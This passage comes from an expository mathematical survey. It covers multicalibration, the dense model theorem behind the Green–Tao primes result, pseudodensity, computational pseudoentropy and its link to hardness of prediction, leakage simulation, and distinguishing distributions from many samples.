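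In another experiment, people saw photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. F was the class of regression trees of depth at most 5 on 33 recorded features of each photograph. A multicalibrated predictor for this class was right 72.2% of the time, while the best of four groups of people was right 67.3% of the time. Even so, the people's guesses correlated with the outcome within each set of photographs that received similar predictions. The people saw the photographs themselves, so they may have used details that the 33 features leave out.

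An expert can therefore be less accurate than a model and still have information that is unavailable to the model. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, uses this point to argue against deciding whether to automate a task by comparing accuracy alone.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied a stricter test to emergency-room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals use a standard risk score, computed from nine recorded items, to help decide whom to admit. The researchers sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups, with identical values on all nine items within each group. No function of those items can separate two patients in the same group. Physicians, who can also examine the patient, made decisions to admit or discharge that still correlated with later harm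 within some of the groups.

The correlation also held among patients with the same overall score, for most values of the score. The data suggest that physicians add information on average, but most of the 669 groups contained only a handful of patients, too few to show which patients benefit from a physician's opinion.

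## Replacing a sparse set by a dense one that passes the same tests

Szemerédi, who proved the regularity lemma for graphs, also proved that a set containing at least a fixed share of the integers up to N, however small that share, contains arithmetic progressions of any chosen length if N is large enough. The theorem doesn't apply to the primes, because only about one in log N of the integers up to N is prime, and that share shrinks towards zero as N grows. Some sparse sets, such as the powers of 2, don't contain even three evenly spaced numbers.

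More precise versions of the theorem let the share shrink slowly as N grows, but the share of primes shrinks faster than they allow. Impagliazzo and McGuire (2020), in *Comparing computational entropies below majority*, report that the best bounds at the time required a share above roughly 1/log log N. At N = 10^100, ignoring constants, that is about 18%, but only about 0.4% of the integers up to N are prime.

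Green and Tao got around this by replacing the primes with a dense set. Reingold and colleagues outline the argument, with some simplification, as follows.

1. Construct a set R of integers that is sparse but pseudorandom, meaning that no test in a certain class can tell it from the set of all integers up to N. Choose it so that the primes make up a fixed share δ of R.
2. The dense model theorem provides a set M that contains a share of about δ of all integers up to N and that the tests cannot tell from the primes. This set is the dense model.
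3. By Szemerédi's theorem, M contains a fixed fraction of all progressions of the chosen length.
4. The tests can tell a set with that many progressions from a set with none. Since they cannot tell M from the primes, the primes contain progressions too.

Only step 1 uses facts about the primes. The other steps work for any dense subset of a pseudorandom set, and Reingold and colleagues call this general claim the hardest and most innovative part of the proof.

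Step 4 needs an explanation, because a test looks at one integer at a time and a progression contains several. Take progressions of length three, and let D be the set of primes up to N. Set d(x) = N/|R| if x is in D, m(x) = 1 if x is in M, and both to 0 elsewhere, so that each function averages about δ. Now pick a start x and a step r at random, treating the integers up to N as a circle so that x + 2r always exists. (A small extra argument deals with progressions that wrap around.) The average of m(x)·m(x + r)·m(x + 2r) is the fraction of progressions that lie in M, and d gives a weighted count for the primes. The two counts differ by

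E[(d − m)(x) · d(x + r) · d(x + 2r)] + E[m(x) · (d − m)(x + r) · d(x + 2r)] + E[m(x) · m(x + r) · (d − m)(x + 2r)].

If we fix the integer z at which d − m appears and average over all progressions with z in that position, each term becomes E[(d − m)(z)·f(z)], where f(z) is the average product of the other two weights. So f is a test, and if all three tests are in F, the counts differ by at most three times the tolerance. If M contains a fraction c of all progressions and the tolerance is well below c/3, the weighted count for the primes is above zero. Progressions with step 0, which are one prime repeated, contribute at most about (log N)²/N to it, so the primes must also contain progressions with nonzero step.

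The set M is not known in advance, so F has to include such tests for every candidate M. Also, d takes values as large as log N, so these tests need not stay between 0 and 1. Tao and Ziegler use related tests, called dual functions, that stay within a bounded interval.

### The theorem and its proof from the regularity lemma

Let X be a finite domain in which all points are equally likely, and let R and D be distributions on X such that D has density δ in R. Suppose that R is pseudorandom with tolerance ε for all functions whose complexity relative to F is at most a certain polynomial in 1/ε. In other words, each of these functions has the same average over R as over X, to within ε. Then there is a distribution M such that

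- M has density at least δ − ε in X, and
- every test f in F has the same average over D as over M, up to an error of order ε/δ.

To illustrate the proof, suppose X has 1,000 points, half of which carry a mark, and the tests in F depend only on the mark. Let R consist of 20 marked and 20 unmarked points. R is perfectly pseudorandom, because half of its points carry the mark, as in X. Let D contain the 20 marked points of R and 10 of the unmarked ones, so that δ = 30/40 = 0.75.

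Trevisan and colleagues define g to be 1 on D and 0 on the rest of R, and apply the regularity lemma with inputs drawn from R. This gives a simple predictor h that averages δ over R and passes every test in F there. In the example, h is 1 on marked points and 0.5 on unmarked points.

The predictor h is a formula that combines a few tests defined on all of X, so it also has values outside R. We can therefore define M by giving each point x of X probability proportional to h(x). In the example, the 500 marked points have weight 1 and the 500 unmarked points have weight 0.5.

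Since h never exceeds 1, the density of M in X is at least E_X[h], the average of h over X. The function h is simple enough for R to be pseudorandom for it, so E_X[h] is within ε of E_R[h] = δ. For the error, take any f in F and follow the chain

δ·E_D[f] = E_R[f·g] ≈ E_R[f·h] ≈ E_X[f·h] = E_X[h]·E_M[f] ≈ δ·E_M[f].

Each approximate equality has error at most ε. The first follows from the regularity lemma, the second from the pseudorandomness of R for f·h, and the third from the bound on the average of h. Dividing by δ shows that the averages of f over D and M differ by at most 3ε/δ. When D and R are distributions instead of sets, the same proof works with g(x) = δ·D(x)/R(x), which lies between 0 and 1 by the density condition.

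The proof depends on h being simple. The function g also passes every test on R, but if we extend it to X by setting it to 0 outside R, its average drops from 0.75 on R to 0.03 on X. R is not pseudorandom for g, because g can be used to recognise members of D.

Dividing by δ means that the predictor may need many more calls to tests when the density is small. If δ = 0.1 and the model's error must be at most 0.01, ε must be about 0.00033, and the predictor may need up to about 9 million calls.

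We can get a model that is a set by including each point x with probability h(x), as with hardcore measures. In the example, this keeps all 500 marked points and about 250 of the unmarked ones. *New Proofs of the Green–Tao–Ziegler Dense Model Theorem* (Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues, 2018) shows that the set almost certainly has density at least (1 − ε)δ and passes the tests with twice the tolerance, provided δε²|X| is large compared with the logarithm of the number of tests.

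### Partition and duality

Green, Tao and Ziegler proved the theorem by repeatedly partitioning the domain. Their version requires R to be pseudorandom against products of several tests, with a tolerance exponentially small in 1/ε and 1/δ. For tests with values 0 and 1, a closer reading of their proof gives a polynomial tolerance, but R then has to be pseudorandom against arbitrary functions of the tests' outputs, and these can require circuits of exponential size, as in the splitting method.

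Reingold and colleagues, and independently Timothy Gowers, found a proof with polynomial bounds that uses duality, through the min-max theorem for games or an equivalent result. They argue by contradiction, assuming that for every candidate M of density δ, some test separates D from M by at least ε.

1. The min-max theorem combines these tests into a single function f̄, a weighted average of tests and their complements 1 − f. For every candidate M at once, the average of f̄ over D exceeds its average over M by at least ε.
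2. Let S be the set containing the share δ of X on which f̄ is largest. S is one of the candidates, so f̄ is larger on D than on S by at least ε on average.
3. It follows that there is a cutoff t for which the share of D with f̄ ≥ t is at least q + ε/2, where q is the share of S with f̄ ≥ t − ε/2.
4. Since q is below 1, some point of S falls short of the lower cutoff, and so does every point outside S. The points that reach it therefore make up exactly a share δq of X. But D has density δ in R, so at least a share δ(q + ε/2) of R reaches the higher cutoff.

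The indicator function of f̄ ≥ t thus averages at least δε/2 more over R than over X. To make this function simple, we replace f̄ with the average of about log(1/(εδ))/ε² tests drawn at random according to its weights. The gap between the two cutoffs allows for the sampling error. Gowers avoids the pair of cutoffs by using max(0, f̄ − t), which changes continuously with f̄. Either way, R is not pseudorandom, which contradicts the assumption.

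In the table, ε is the error of the final model.

| Proof | Functions for which R must be pseudorandom | Tolerance for R | Explicit model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | products of polynomially many tests | exponentially small in 1/ε and 1/δ | yes, of exponential complexity |
| Partition, tests with values 0 and 1 | any function of polynomially many tests | polynomial in ε and δ | yes, of exponential complexity |
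| Duality | a cutoff applied to a sum of about log(1/(εδ))/ε² tests | of order εδ | no |
| Regularity lemma | functions of complexity polynomial in 1/(εδ) | of order εδ | yes, of polynomial complexity |

The duality proof also gives the version with products, but with the same exponential loss. It approximates the cutoff by a polynomial in f̄, so at least one power of f̄ in the polynomial must separate R from X. A power of an average of tests is an average of products of tests, so some product also separates them. But the polynomial's coefficients can be exponentially large, so the separation may be exponentially small.

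This loss matters less in combinatorics, where ε and δ are usually constants and products of tests are often tests themselves. In graphs, for example, if one test picks out the edges from S₁ to T₁ and another picks out those from S₂ to T₂, their product picks out the edges from S₁ ∩ S₂ to T₁ ∩ T₂. Reingold and colleagues use this to extend Szemerédi's regularity lemma to sparse graphs. They take a sparse graph G whose edges no such test can distinguish from randomly placed ones, and a subgraph H with a share δ of its edges. The dense model theorem gives a dense graph H′ in which the share of edges between any two disjoint vertex sets is nearly the same as in H. Szemerédi's lemma applies to H′, and the resulting partition also works for H. Yoshiharu Kohayakawa and Vojtěch Rödl had already proved regularity lemmas for sparse graphs by other means.

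### Sets that only look dense

The duality proof uses R only in step 4, to get from D to X. If we leave R out, the proof shows that when D has no dense model, some simple function f satisfies E_X[f] < δ·E_D[f], by a margin of order εδ. It is therefore enough to assume that this never happens. Impagliazzo introduced the corresponding definition. A distribution D is δ-pseudodense in X, with slack ε, if every f in the class satisfies

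E_X[f] ≥ δ·E_D[f] − ε.

If D really has density δ, this holds for every function with ε = 0, by the definition of density.

Suppose we have only the 30 points of D, of which 20 are marked, and know nothing about R. The test for the mark equals 1 on half of X and on two thirds of D, so it requires 1/2 ≥ δ·(2/3), or δ ≤ 0.75. The test for unmarked points allows δ up to 1.5, and the constant test up to 1. So 0.75 is the largest δ for which D is δ-pseudodense, which is 25 times its true density of 0.03. The set of 500 marked and 250 unmarked points is a model, since two thirds of its points are marked, as in D.

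If 24 of the 30 points were marked, the mark test would require δ ≤ 0.625. No set of 750 points could then be an exact model, because at most two thirds of its points could be marked, compared with 80% of D. If F contained a test for exactly these 30 points, D would be only 0.03-pseudodense and its only exact model would be D itself.

For every test class, a distribution that has a model of density δ also has density δ in some pseudorandom distribution, which in turn implies δ-pseudodensity. Impagliazzo and McGuire prove the first implication by replacing the model with D. In the example, X consists of the 750 points of M and 250 unmarked points. If we draw from D with probability 0.75 and from those 250 points otherwise, the mark appears with probability 0.75·(2/3) = 0.5, so the new distribution looks like X. Conversely, the dense model theorem shows that pseudodensity implies the existence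 of a dense model, but it needs pseudodensity for a larger class of functions than F.

Impagliazzo also derived the theorem from the hardcore lemma, and the example shows how. Suppose we draw a point from D with probability 3/7 and from X with probability 4/7, and try to guess where it came from. Always guessing X is wrong 3/7 of the time, and 0.75-pseudodensity means precisely that no function in the class does better. The hardcore lemma with Holenstein's density gives a hardcore measure with density 6/7. Ignoring ε, the two sources must be equally common in this measure, since otherwise a constant guess would beat a coin flip. Each source therefore contributes 3/7 of all draws, which is all the draws from D and three quarters of those from X. No test can tell these two parts apart, so the part from X is a model of D with density 0.75. Impagliazzo's original lemma gives only half the density,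 so its measure might cover only half of the draws from D.

### A model for every piece

Casacuberta and colleagues use multicalibration to find models without assuming that D is pseudodense. They draw a point from D or X with equal probability, label it with its source, and set the target to 1 if it came from D. A point that can come from both therefore counts as two inputs, but the tests ignore the label. The multicalibration theorem then gives a low-complexity partition.

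Let P be a piece that is not too small, and let v be the fraction of draws in P that come from D. The target looks constant on P, so by the earlier lemma about such pieces, inputs with outcome 1 look like inputs with outcome 0. That is, no test in F can distinguish the part of D in P from the part of X in P by more than ε/(v(1 − v)), so the part of X in P is a model for the part of D in P.

In the example, the pieces are the marked and the unmarked points. The 500 marked points are a model for the 20 marked points of D, and the 500 unmarked points are a model for the other 10. To combine the models, we choose a piece with the probability that D gives it, and then draw a random point of X from that piece. Here the probabilities are 2/3 for the marked piece and 1/3 for the unmarked piece. Each marked point then has probability 1/750 and each unmarked point 1/1,500, which is the distribution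 M from the proof with the regularity lemma.

D(P) and X(P) are the shares of D and X that lie in a piece P. The combined model multiplies each point's probability under X by D(P)/X(P), where P is the piece containing the point, so its density is the smallest ratio X(P)/D(P) over all pieces. In the example, the ratio is 0.75 for the marked piece and 1.5 for the unmarked one, so the density is 0.75.

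If D is δ-pseudodense for a class that includes the tests for whether x is in P, the definition gives X(P) ≥ δ·D(P) − ε for every piece P. The density is therefore at least δ, up to terms of order ε, excluding pieces that are tiny or come almost entirely from one source. The same inequality, ignoring the slack, gives 1 − v ≥ δ/2. The error on a piece, weighted by D(P), is ε·(D(P) + X(P))/(1 − v). These errors add up to at most 4ε/δ, which recovers the original theorem.

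Without pseudodensity, the version with pieces still holds but may be uninformative. If F contains a test for the 30 points of D, those points can form their own piece. The part of X in this piece is D itself, so the model is exact but has density only 0.03.

### Where the theorem fails

The slack in the definition of pseudodensity cannot be much larger than εδ. Impagliazzo and McGuire recall an example that shows this for any class containing the membership test for a particular set. Let D now be a set of 675 of the 1,000 points. It is 0.75-pseudodense with slack 0.075 for every possible function, because E_X[f] is at least 0.675·E_D[f]. The test for membership in D equals 1 on all of D but on at most 90% of any distribution with density 0.75, so every such distribution has an error of at least 0.1 as a model of D. Here ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.75, so the slack is exactly εδ.

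A more serious failure occurs when the tests are too weak to count. Both proofs with polynomial bounds add up the outputs of many tests and apply a cutoff, which amounts to a majority vote. If F is closed under majority votes, the theorem holds for F without enlarging the class. Impagliazzo and McGuire show that without such votes the theorem itself can be false.

Their main example is a string of independent coin flips, each slightly more likely to be 0 than 1. Suppose there are 10,000 flips, each 1 with probability 0.45. About half of these strings have at most 4,500 ones, while a string of fair flips has so few with probability around 10⁻²³. Counting the ones therefore shows that the biased strings do not look dense.

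Tests that cannot count may fail to detect this, but the strings still have no dense model. If a distribution has density δ in the uniform distribution on n-bit strings, the probability that a bit is 1 differs from 1/2 by at most √(log₂(1/δ)/n), averaged over the n positions. For δ = 1/2 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.01. For the biased flips, the difference is 0.05 in every position, so any model of density 1/2 has an error of at least 0.04 on some test that reads a single bit.

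Impagliazzo and McGuire prove that coin flips with a suitable bias are pseudodense, but not dense in any pseudorandom distribution, for two standard classes of tests. The first is constant-depth circuits up to a certain size, whose gates may have any number of inputs. The second is low-degree polynomials over a finite field, for which the slack in the pseudodensity condition can be arbitrarily small. Boaz Barak and colleagues had previously shown that a pseudodense distribution need not have a dense model, but only for programs with limited memory that read each input bit once.

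For constant-depth circuits, even a distribution that is dense in a pseudorandom one may have no dense model. A simplified version of the construction randomly assigns the n positions of a string to K buckets, where K is much smaller than n, and gives all positions in a bucket the same fair coin flip. (The actual construction fills some positions with independent flips.) The circuits cannot distinguish the result from n fair flips. The fraction δ of these strings with the fewest ones among the K flips is dense in this pseudorandom distribution, but its bits have a bias of order √(log(1/δ)/K), which is too large for a dense model on n-bit strings.

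More generally, suppose that small constant-depth circuits, even with calls to functions in F, cannot compute majority on a number of bits that grows as ε shrinks. Then some distribution of biased coin flips is pseudodense with slack εδ but has no model of density δ with error ε. Green, Tao and Ziegler's version multiplies tests instead of taking majority votes, but it requires density in a distribution that is pseudorandom with exponentially small tolerance. The results of Impagliazzo and McGuire suggest that this trade-off is necessary.

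The hardcore lemma implies the dense model theorem, so the lemma also fails in these settings if the hardness assumption does not cover majority votes. Impagliazzo and McGuire believe these are the first recorded cases where the hardcore lemma is false.

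## Measuring how random an output looks to limited tests

The dense model theorem can be restated in terms of entropy, the standard measure of randomness. In the last example, D was a random choice among 30 of 1,000 points, so its entropy was log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. Its model gave no point a probability above 1/750, so the model's entropy was at least 9.5 bits. The tests could not distinguish D from the model, so under those tests D appeared to have almost twice its actual entropy. Cryptographers call the larger figure pseudoentropy.

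### Three kinds of entropy

An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. Seeing a fair coin land heads carries 1 bit, and an event with probability 1/8 carries 3. The Shannon entropy of a random variable Y is its average surprise,

H(Y) = Σ Pr[Y = y] · log₂(1/Pr[Y = y]),

where the sum runs over all values y. Min-entropy, as before, depends only on the most likely value:

H_min(Y) = log₂(1/max Pr[Y = y]).

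If Y has min-entropy k, the best guess at Y is right with probability 2^(−k). Shannon entropy can be much larger than min-entropy. Suppose a faulty device outputs a fixed string half of the time and a random 100-bit string otherwise. Its output has about 51 bits of Shannon entropy but only 1 bit of min-entropy, so it would be useless as a secret key.

Often an observer sees some input X before guessing Y. The conditional Shannon entropy H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y given X = x, averaged over x. For min-entropy, it is more useful to average the guessing probabilities first and take the logarithm afterwards. The result is the average min-entropy,

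−log₂ E[max Pr[Y = y | X = x]],

where the maximum is over y and the average is over x. With this order, average min-entropy k still means that the best guesser who sees X is right with probability 2^(−k). If the best guess is right half of the time on group A and 90% of the time on group B, it is right 70% of the time overall, so the average min-entropy is log₂(1/0.7), or 0.51 bits. Averaging the min-entropies of the two groups, 1 and 0.15, would give 0.58, which doesn't correspond to any guesser's success rate.

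### Entropy that only limited observers see

Y has pseudoentropy at least k given X if there is another variable Z such that

- no test in F can tell the pair (X, Y) from the pair (X, Z), within the tolerance, and
- Z has true entropy at least k given X.

The definition works for each kind of entropy. With average min-entropy, it gives pseudo-average-min-entropy. When outcomes are 0 or 1, Z is a predictor h, and the first condition is multiaccuracy. The definition also requires the predictions to be as uncertain as possible.

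On the 1,000 inputs, the input determines the outcome, so the true entropy of the outcome given the input is 0 by every measure. The predictor with 0.5 on A and 0.9 on B passes every test that depends only on the group. Its Shannon entropy is 1 bit on A and 0.47 bits on B, which averages to 0.73 bits, and its average min-entropy is 0.51 bits. At ε = 0, no passing predictor has higher entropy by either measure, because its predictions must average 0.5 on A and 0.9 on B, and varying them around those averages cannot raise the entropy.

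Adding a test can lower one kind of pseudoentropy without changing another. Suppose F gains the earlier test for 100 inputs in B, including all 50 with outcome 0. To pass, predictions must now average 0.5 on those inputs and 1 on the other 400. The Shannon pseudoentropy falls from 0.73 to 0.6 bits, because 400 outcomes have become certain. The pseudo-average-min-entropy stays at 0.51 bits, because the test doesn't improve the best guesses, which are still right 70% of the time overall.

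### Pseudoentropy as difficulty of prediction

In 2012, Vadhan and Zheng proved that pseudoentropy and difficulty of prediction are equivalent. Their theorems concern outcomes whose length in bits is at most a constant times log n, where n is the input length. The tests are all polynomial-size circuits, and the errors are negligible, meaning smaller than one over any polynomial in n.

For average min-entropy, Y has pseudoentropy at least k given X exactly when no polynomial-size circuit can guess Y from X with probability noticeably above 2^(−k). To see that pseudoentropy limits guessing, let Z be a variable that has average min-entropy at least k given X and that polynomial-size tests cannot distinguish from Y. A circuit can guess Z from X with probability at most 2^(−k). Guessing the outcome and checking the guess is itself a test, so a circuit that guessed Y noticeably more often would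 distinguish Y from Z.

To prove the other direction, we have to construct Z from the failure of every guesser. When the outcome is a single bit, this is equivalent to the hardcore lemma with Holenstein's density. If g is δ-hard, we take a hardcore set containing a 2δ fraction of the domain, replace the outcomes in it with fair coin flips, and keep the other outcomes. The tests do not distinguish the new outcomes from the original ones, and the best guess at the new outcomes is right with probability (1 − 2δ) + δ = 1 − δ. In the example, δ is 0.3 and the hardcore set has 600 inputs, which again gives log₂(1/0.7).

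Gopalan and colleagues describe this construction as the mirror image of the masking channel. The channel randomises the outcomes outside the hardcore set so that everything looks like noise, while this construction randomises the outcomes inside the set so that the result still looks like g.

The Shannon version compares how random Y looks with how random it is. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

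log₂(true probability of the outcome / probability the sampler gives it).

Y has pseudoentropy at least k bits above its true entropy exactly when every efficient sampler that imitates Y from X has KL divergence at least k, up to negligible errors. In the example, every true probability is 1, so the divergence is the sampler's average log loss in bits. The lowest loss for a sampler given only the group is 0.73 bits.

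Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, point out a difference between the two theorems. Average min-entropy does not distinguish outcomes that are truly random from outcomes that are merely hard to compute, whereas the Shannon gap, between pseudoentropy and true entropy, counts only the second kind. If Y is a fair coin flip independent of X, nobody can guess it better than chance, so its pseudo-average-min-entropy is 1. But a sampler that flips its own coin imitates Y perfectly, so the Shannon gap is 0.

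Cryptographers care about this gap because they can turn it into pseudorandom bits. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. In the 1990s, Johan Håstad and colleagues showed how to build a pseudorandom generator from any such function. Their construction first extracts bits that are hard to predict, then uses them to get pseudoentropy. Vadhan and Zheng's theorem gives the pseudoentropy directly, which makes the generator simpler and more efficient. Their uniform min-max theorem extends the result from circuits to efficient algorithms.

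### A single partition for every kind of entropy

Casacuberta and colleagues used multicalibration to remove the hardness assumption. For any Y, there is a partition of the inputs such that none of the tests can tell Y from Z, where Z is drawn at random from the distribution of outcomes in the piece that contains x.

Within a piece, Z doesn't depend on x. If the tests can recognise the pieces, any other variable W that passes the tests must have nearly the same distribution of outcomes on each piece. So W can differ from Z only by depending more on x, which lowers its entropy. This holds for Shannon entropy, average min-entropy and every other entropy given by a concave function, so the same Z works for all of them. The best guesser again answers with the most common outcome in the piece.

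The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the length of the outcome. With one-bit outcomes, a prediction is a single number, and about 1/ε pieces are enough. With ℓ-bit outcomes, a prediction is a probability distribution over L = 2^ℓ values, and inputs share a piece only if their whole distributions nearly agree. Covering all such distributions to within a total error of ε takes about (1/ε)^(L−1) cells, ignoring constants. At ε = 0.1, that is 10 cells for one bit, 10 million for three bits and 10^255 for eight bits.

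The complexity is thus exponential in L and doubly exponential in ℓ, so the multicalibration proof covers only outcomes of constant length, whereas Vadhan and Zheng's theorems allow ℓ to grow like log n.

### One inequality per entropy

Hu and Vadhan avoid the partition by requiring much less than calibration. The table compares three of the earlier predictors, all of which pass every test that depends only on the group. The implied accuracy is how often the likelier outcome would occur if the predictions were correct, and the entropy is the expected log loss under the same assumption.

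| Predictor | Implied accuracy | Actual accuracy | Shannon entropy (bits) | Actual log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on A, 0.9 on B | 70% | 70% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 on 500 inputs, 0.45 on the rest | 75% | 75% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| coin flip between 0 and 1 on A, 0.9 on B | 95% | 70% | 0.23 | infinite |

The coin predictor's entropy is far below what the tests allow, so multiaccuracy alone is not enough here either.

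To exclude such predictors it is enough that the actual loss should exceed the implied loss by at most ε. For Shannon entropy the loss is the log loss. The KL divergence from the truth to the predictions equals the log loss minus the true entropy. So if the log loss is at most the entropy of the predictions plus ε, then

(entropy of the predictions) − (true entropy) ≥ (KL divergence) − ε.

The left side measures how much randomness the predictor adds, and the right side measures how badly it imitates the truth. For average min-entropy, the corresponding condition is that the implied accuracy exceeds the actual accuracy by at most ε.

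Every entropy given by a concave function has its own loss and therefore its own condition, which Hu and Vadhan call weight-restricted calibration. This condition is a single inequality, whereas full calibration constrains every predicted value separately.

Another example is collision probability, the chance that two independent draws agree, which is used in the analysis of hash functions. The predictor with 0.5 on A and 0.9 on B has collision probability 0.66, compared with 1 for the true outcomes. The difference, 0.34, equals the predictor's average squared error, summed over both possible outcomes.

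The construction is a version of the correction method that keeps a running score for each of the L outcomes at each input.

1. Start with all scores at 0. The predicted probability of an outcome is proportional to e raised to its score, so every outcome starts equally likely.
2. If the predictor fails a test in F, change each outcome's score by ε times the value that the test gives that outcome, in the direction that reduces the error.
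3. If the actual loss for some entropy exceeds the implied loss by more than ε, correct the scores in the same way, with a function of the current prediction in place of the test.
4. Stop when neither kind of failure remains.

The KL divergence from the truth, measured with natural logarithms, is at most ln L at the start. Each correction lowers it by at least ε²/4, so there are at most 4·ln L/ε² corrections. At ε = 0.1, that is 277 corrections for one-bit outcomes (L = 2) and 2,218 for eight-bit outcomes (L = 256), compared with 10^255 cells in the partition for eight-bit outcomes.

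A single function produced in this way passes the tests, and for each of several kinds of entropy, its entropy is within 2ε of the highest that any variable can have while passing a somewhat larger class of tests. If we run the construction with slightly larger tests, the resulting function is also an omnipredictor, meaning that for each of the corresponding losses it approximates the truth nearly as well as any function of the original size can.

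The second predictor in the table shows why the larger class of tests matters. It has less entropy than the first, although both meet all the conditions. Its two predictions split the inputs differently from the group, and tests that can run the predictor can detect this split. Any variable that also passes those tests must average 0.95 on one half and 0.45 on the other, so its entropy is at most 0.64 bits.

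The slope of each entropy function must be bounded and easy to compute. Shannon entropy's slope is not bounded, because the logarithm is unbounded near 0. Hu and Vadhan fix this by mixing a small share ε of the uniform distribution into every prediction.

The condition on computation is necessary. Hu and Vadhan construct an artificial kind of entropy for which every suitable function has size exponential in L, even though F contains only one very simple test. Their example has exponentially many inputs, each a string of n bits that marks a subset of n possible outcomes, and any two of these subsets overlap very little. Each subset is split in half, and an independent coin flip for each input decides which half the true outcome comes from.

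The test checks whether the outcome lies in the input's subset, so a passing predictor puts at least 95% of its probability there. Predictions that put much probability on the wrong half have low entropy, so to have nearly as much entropy as the truth, a predictor must put at least 60% on the correct half, on average. Since the coin flips are independent, it has to store a large part of exponentially many of them. Full calibration would imply the entropy condition, so calibrated multiaccuracy and multicalibration also need exponential size in this example.

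### The maximum-entropy algorithm

These theorems lose something in the size of the tests and in the tolerance. Gopalan and colleagues characterize pseudoentropy without either loss. They use MaxEnt, a method from 1990s research on natural language, which selects the predictor with the highest entropy among those that match a given set of averages. Here the predictor must match the averages of the tests in F to within ε.

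For Shannon entropy and one-bit outcomes, the result is an equality between two quantities:

- the highest entropy of any predictor that passes every test in F with tolerance ε, and
- the lowest value of the average log loss plus ε·Σ|w_f| over all choices of weights in logistic regression on the tests.

The second is the penalised logistic regression discussed earlier. On the 1,000 inputs with ε = 0.05, the highest-entropy predictor gives 0.5 on A and 0.8 on B, the lowest value the tolerance permits there. Its entropy is 0.86 bits. Penalised logistic regression gives the same predictor, and its average log loss of 0.76 bits and penalty of 0.10 bits add up to that entropy.

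Let p be the predictor from logistic regression. At the minimum, every test with a nonzero weight has an error of exactly ε, with the same sign as its weight, so Σ w_f·E[f·(g − p)] equals ε·Σ|w_f|. This sum is also the entropy of p minus its log loss, so the entropy of p equals its log loss plus the penalty ε·Σ|w_f|.

Let q be any other predictor that passes. The entropy of q is at most the log loss of p on outcomes drawn from q, because q's own log loss on those outcomes equals its entropy and no predictor has a lower one. The log loss of p equals the entropy of p minus Σ w_f·E[f·(q − p)]. If w_f is positive, the average of f·p is as low as the tolerance permits, so the average of f·q cannot be lower. If w_f is negative, the average of f·p is as high as the tolerance permits, so the average of f·q cannot be higher. Every term in the sum is therefore at least 0, so q has no more entropy than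 p.

The equality extends to more than two outcomes and to other entropies, each with its own loss. But it handles only one entropy at a time, and the weighted sum can combine any number of tests. Hu and Vadhan's theorem is approximate, but its function is a small circuit and works for many entropies at once.

### Faking leaked information

Cryptographers use the same constructions to show that a system stays secure when some secret information leaks. The leakage simulation lemma, which Dimitar Jetchev and Krzysztof Pietrzak proved in 2014, guarantees a simulator of the kind Chen and colleagues studied. For an attacker who sees X and ℓ leaked bits Y, the simulator is an efficient randomized function h whose output h(X) can replace Y. Hu and Vadhan identify the lemma as the regularity lemma for more than two outcomes.

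Hu and Vadhan's bound on the number of corrections grows only like ℓ/ε². This is consistent with the factor of 2^ℓ/ε² that Chen and colleagues proved necessary for black-box simulators, because Hu and Vadhan count a test as one circuit that gives its answers for all 2^ℓ values of the leak at once. A test that examines one value at a time has to run 2^ℓ times to do that.

The lemma leads to a chain rule for computational entropy, which says that ℓ leaked bits reduce pseudoentropy by at most ℓ. Suppose that X looks like a variable X′ with true min-entropy k. Then:

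1. (X, Y) looks like (X, h(X)), by the lemma.
2. (X, h(X)) looks like (X′, h(X′)), provided that X looks like X′ even to tests large enough to run h.
3. X′ has average min-entropy at least k − ℓ given h(X′). For each of the 2^ℓ possible leaks, the chance that this leak occurs and that the best guess at X′ is right is at most 2^(−k). Adding these up gives at most 2^(ℓ−k).

So X has pseudo-average-min-entropy at least k − ℓ given Y. For example, suppose a generator stretches a 128-bit seed to 256 bits that look random. If an attacker learns any 10 bits of information about the seed, the output still looks as if it had 246 bits of entropy, although its true entropy is at most 128 bits.

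The size of h matters in Step 2. If the generator is secure against circuits of size 2^80 and ε is 0.01, the factor 2^ℓ/ε² is about 10 million, so the guarantee after the leak covers circuits of size about 2^57, ignoring constants. With ε = 2^(−20), which is closer to what a security proof would need, it covers only circuits of size 2^30.

Steps 1 and 2 work for any X′ that looks like X, whatever its entropy. In 2011 Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs used a lemma of this kind to study succinct non-interactive arguments, which are proofs much shorter than the computations they certify. Let X be a random true statement, Y a short proof of it, and X′ a random false statement that no efficient test can tell from a true one. Then h(X′) looks like a valid proof of the false statement X′. Somebody could therefore cheat in principle, but computing h takes time exponential in the length of the proof,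 so the attack isn't practical.

It does rule out a common kind of security proof, one that shows that any successful cheater, used as a black box, could help break some standard cryptographic assumption. Such an argument would work equally well if the cheater's output were replaced by true statements with genuine proofs, which look the same and are easy to generate, so the assumption would already be false. Gentry and Wichs proved this for circuits, assuming that some one-way functions are extremely hard to invert, and Vadhan and Zheng extended it to efficient algorithms.

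## Telling two distributions apart from many samples

The tests in the theorems so far receive a single sample. Someone attacking a cryptographic system can often collect many, and small advantages then add up. Suppose a test receives k independent samples, all from a distribution D₀ or all from a distribution D₁. The joint distribution of the k samples is called a product distribution. The test's advantage is the difference between the probabilities that it outputs 1 in the two cases. If no test in a class has an advantage above d on one sample, how large can the advantage be on k samples?

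### Tests without limits

With unlimited computing power, the best advantage on one sample is the total variation distance between D₀ and D₁, which is half the sum of |D₀(x) − D₁(x)| over all x. If this distance is d, the best advantage on k samples is at most 1 − (1 − d)^k. To prove this, we draw k independent pairs, each with one sample from D₀ and one from D₁, so that the two samples in a pair are equal with probability 1 − d. The samples match in all k pairs with probability (1 − d)^k, and when they do, the test gives the same answer on both sequences. For d = 0.1 and k = 20, the bound is about 0.88.

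Some pairs of distributions reach this bound and others stay far below it. Compare two pairs of coins, both with d = 0.1:

| Probability of heads | Best advantage, 1 flip | Best advantage, 20 flips | Squared Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 or 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.005 |

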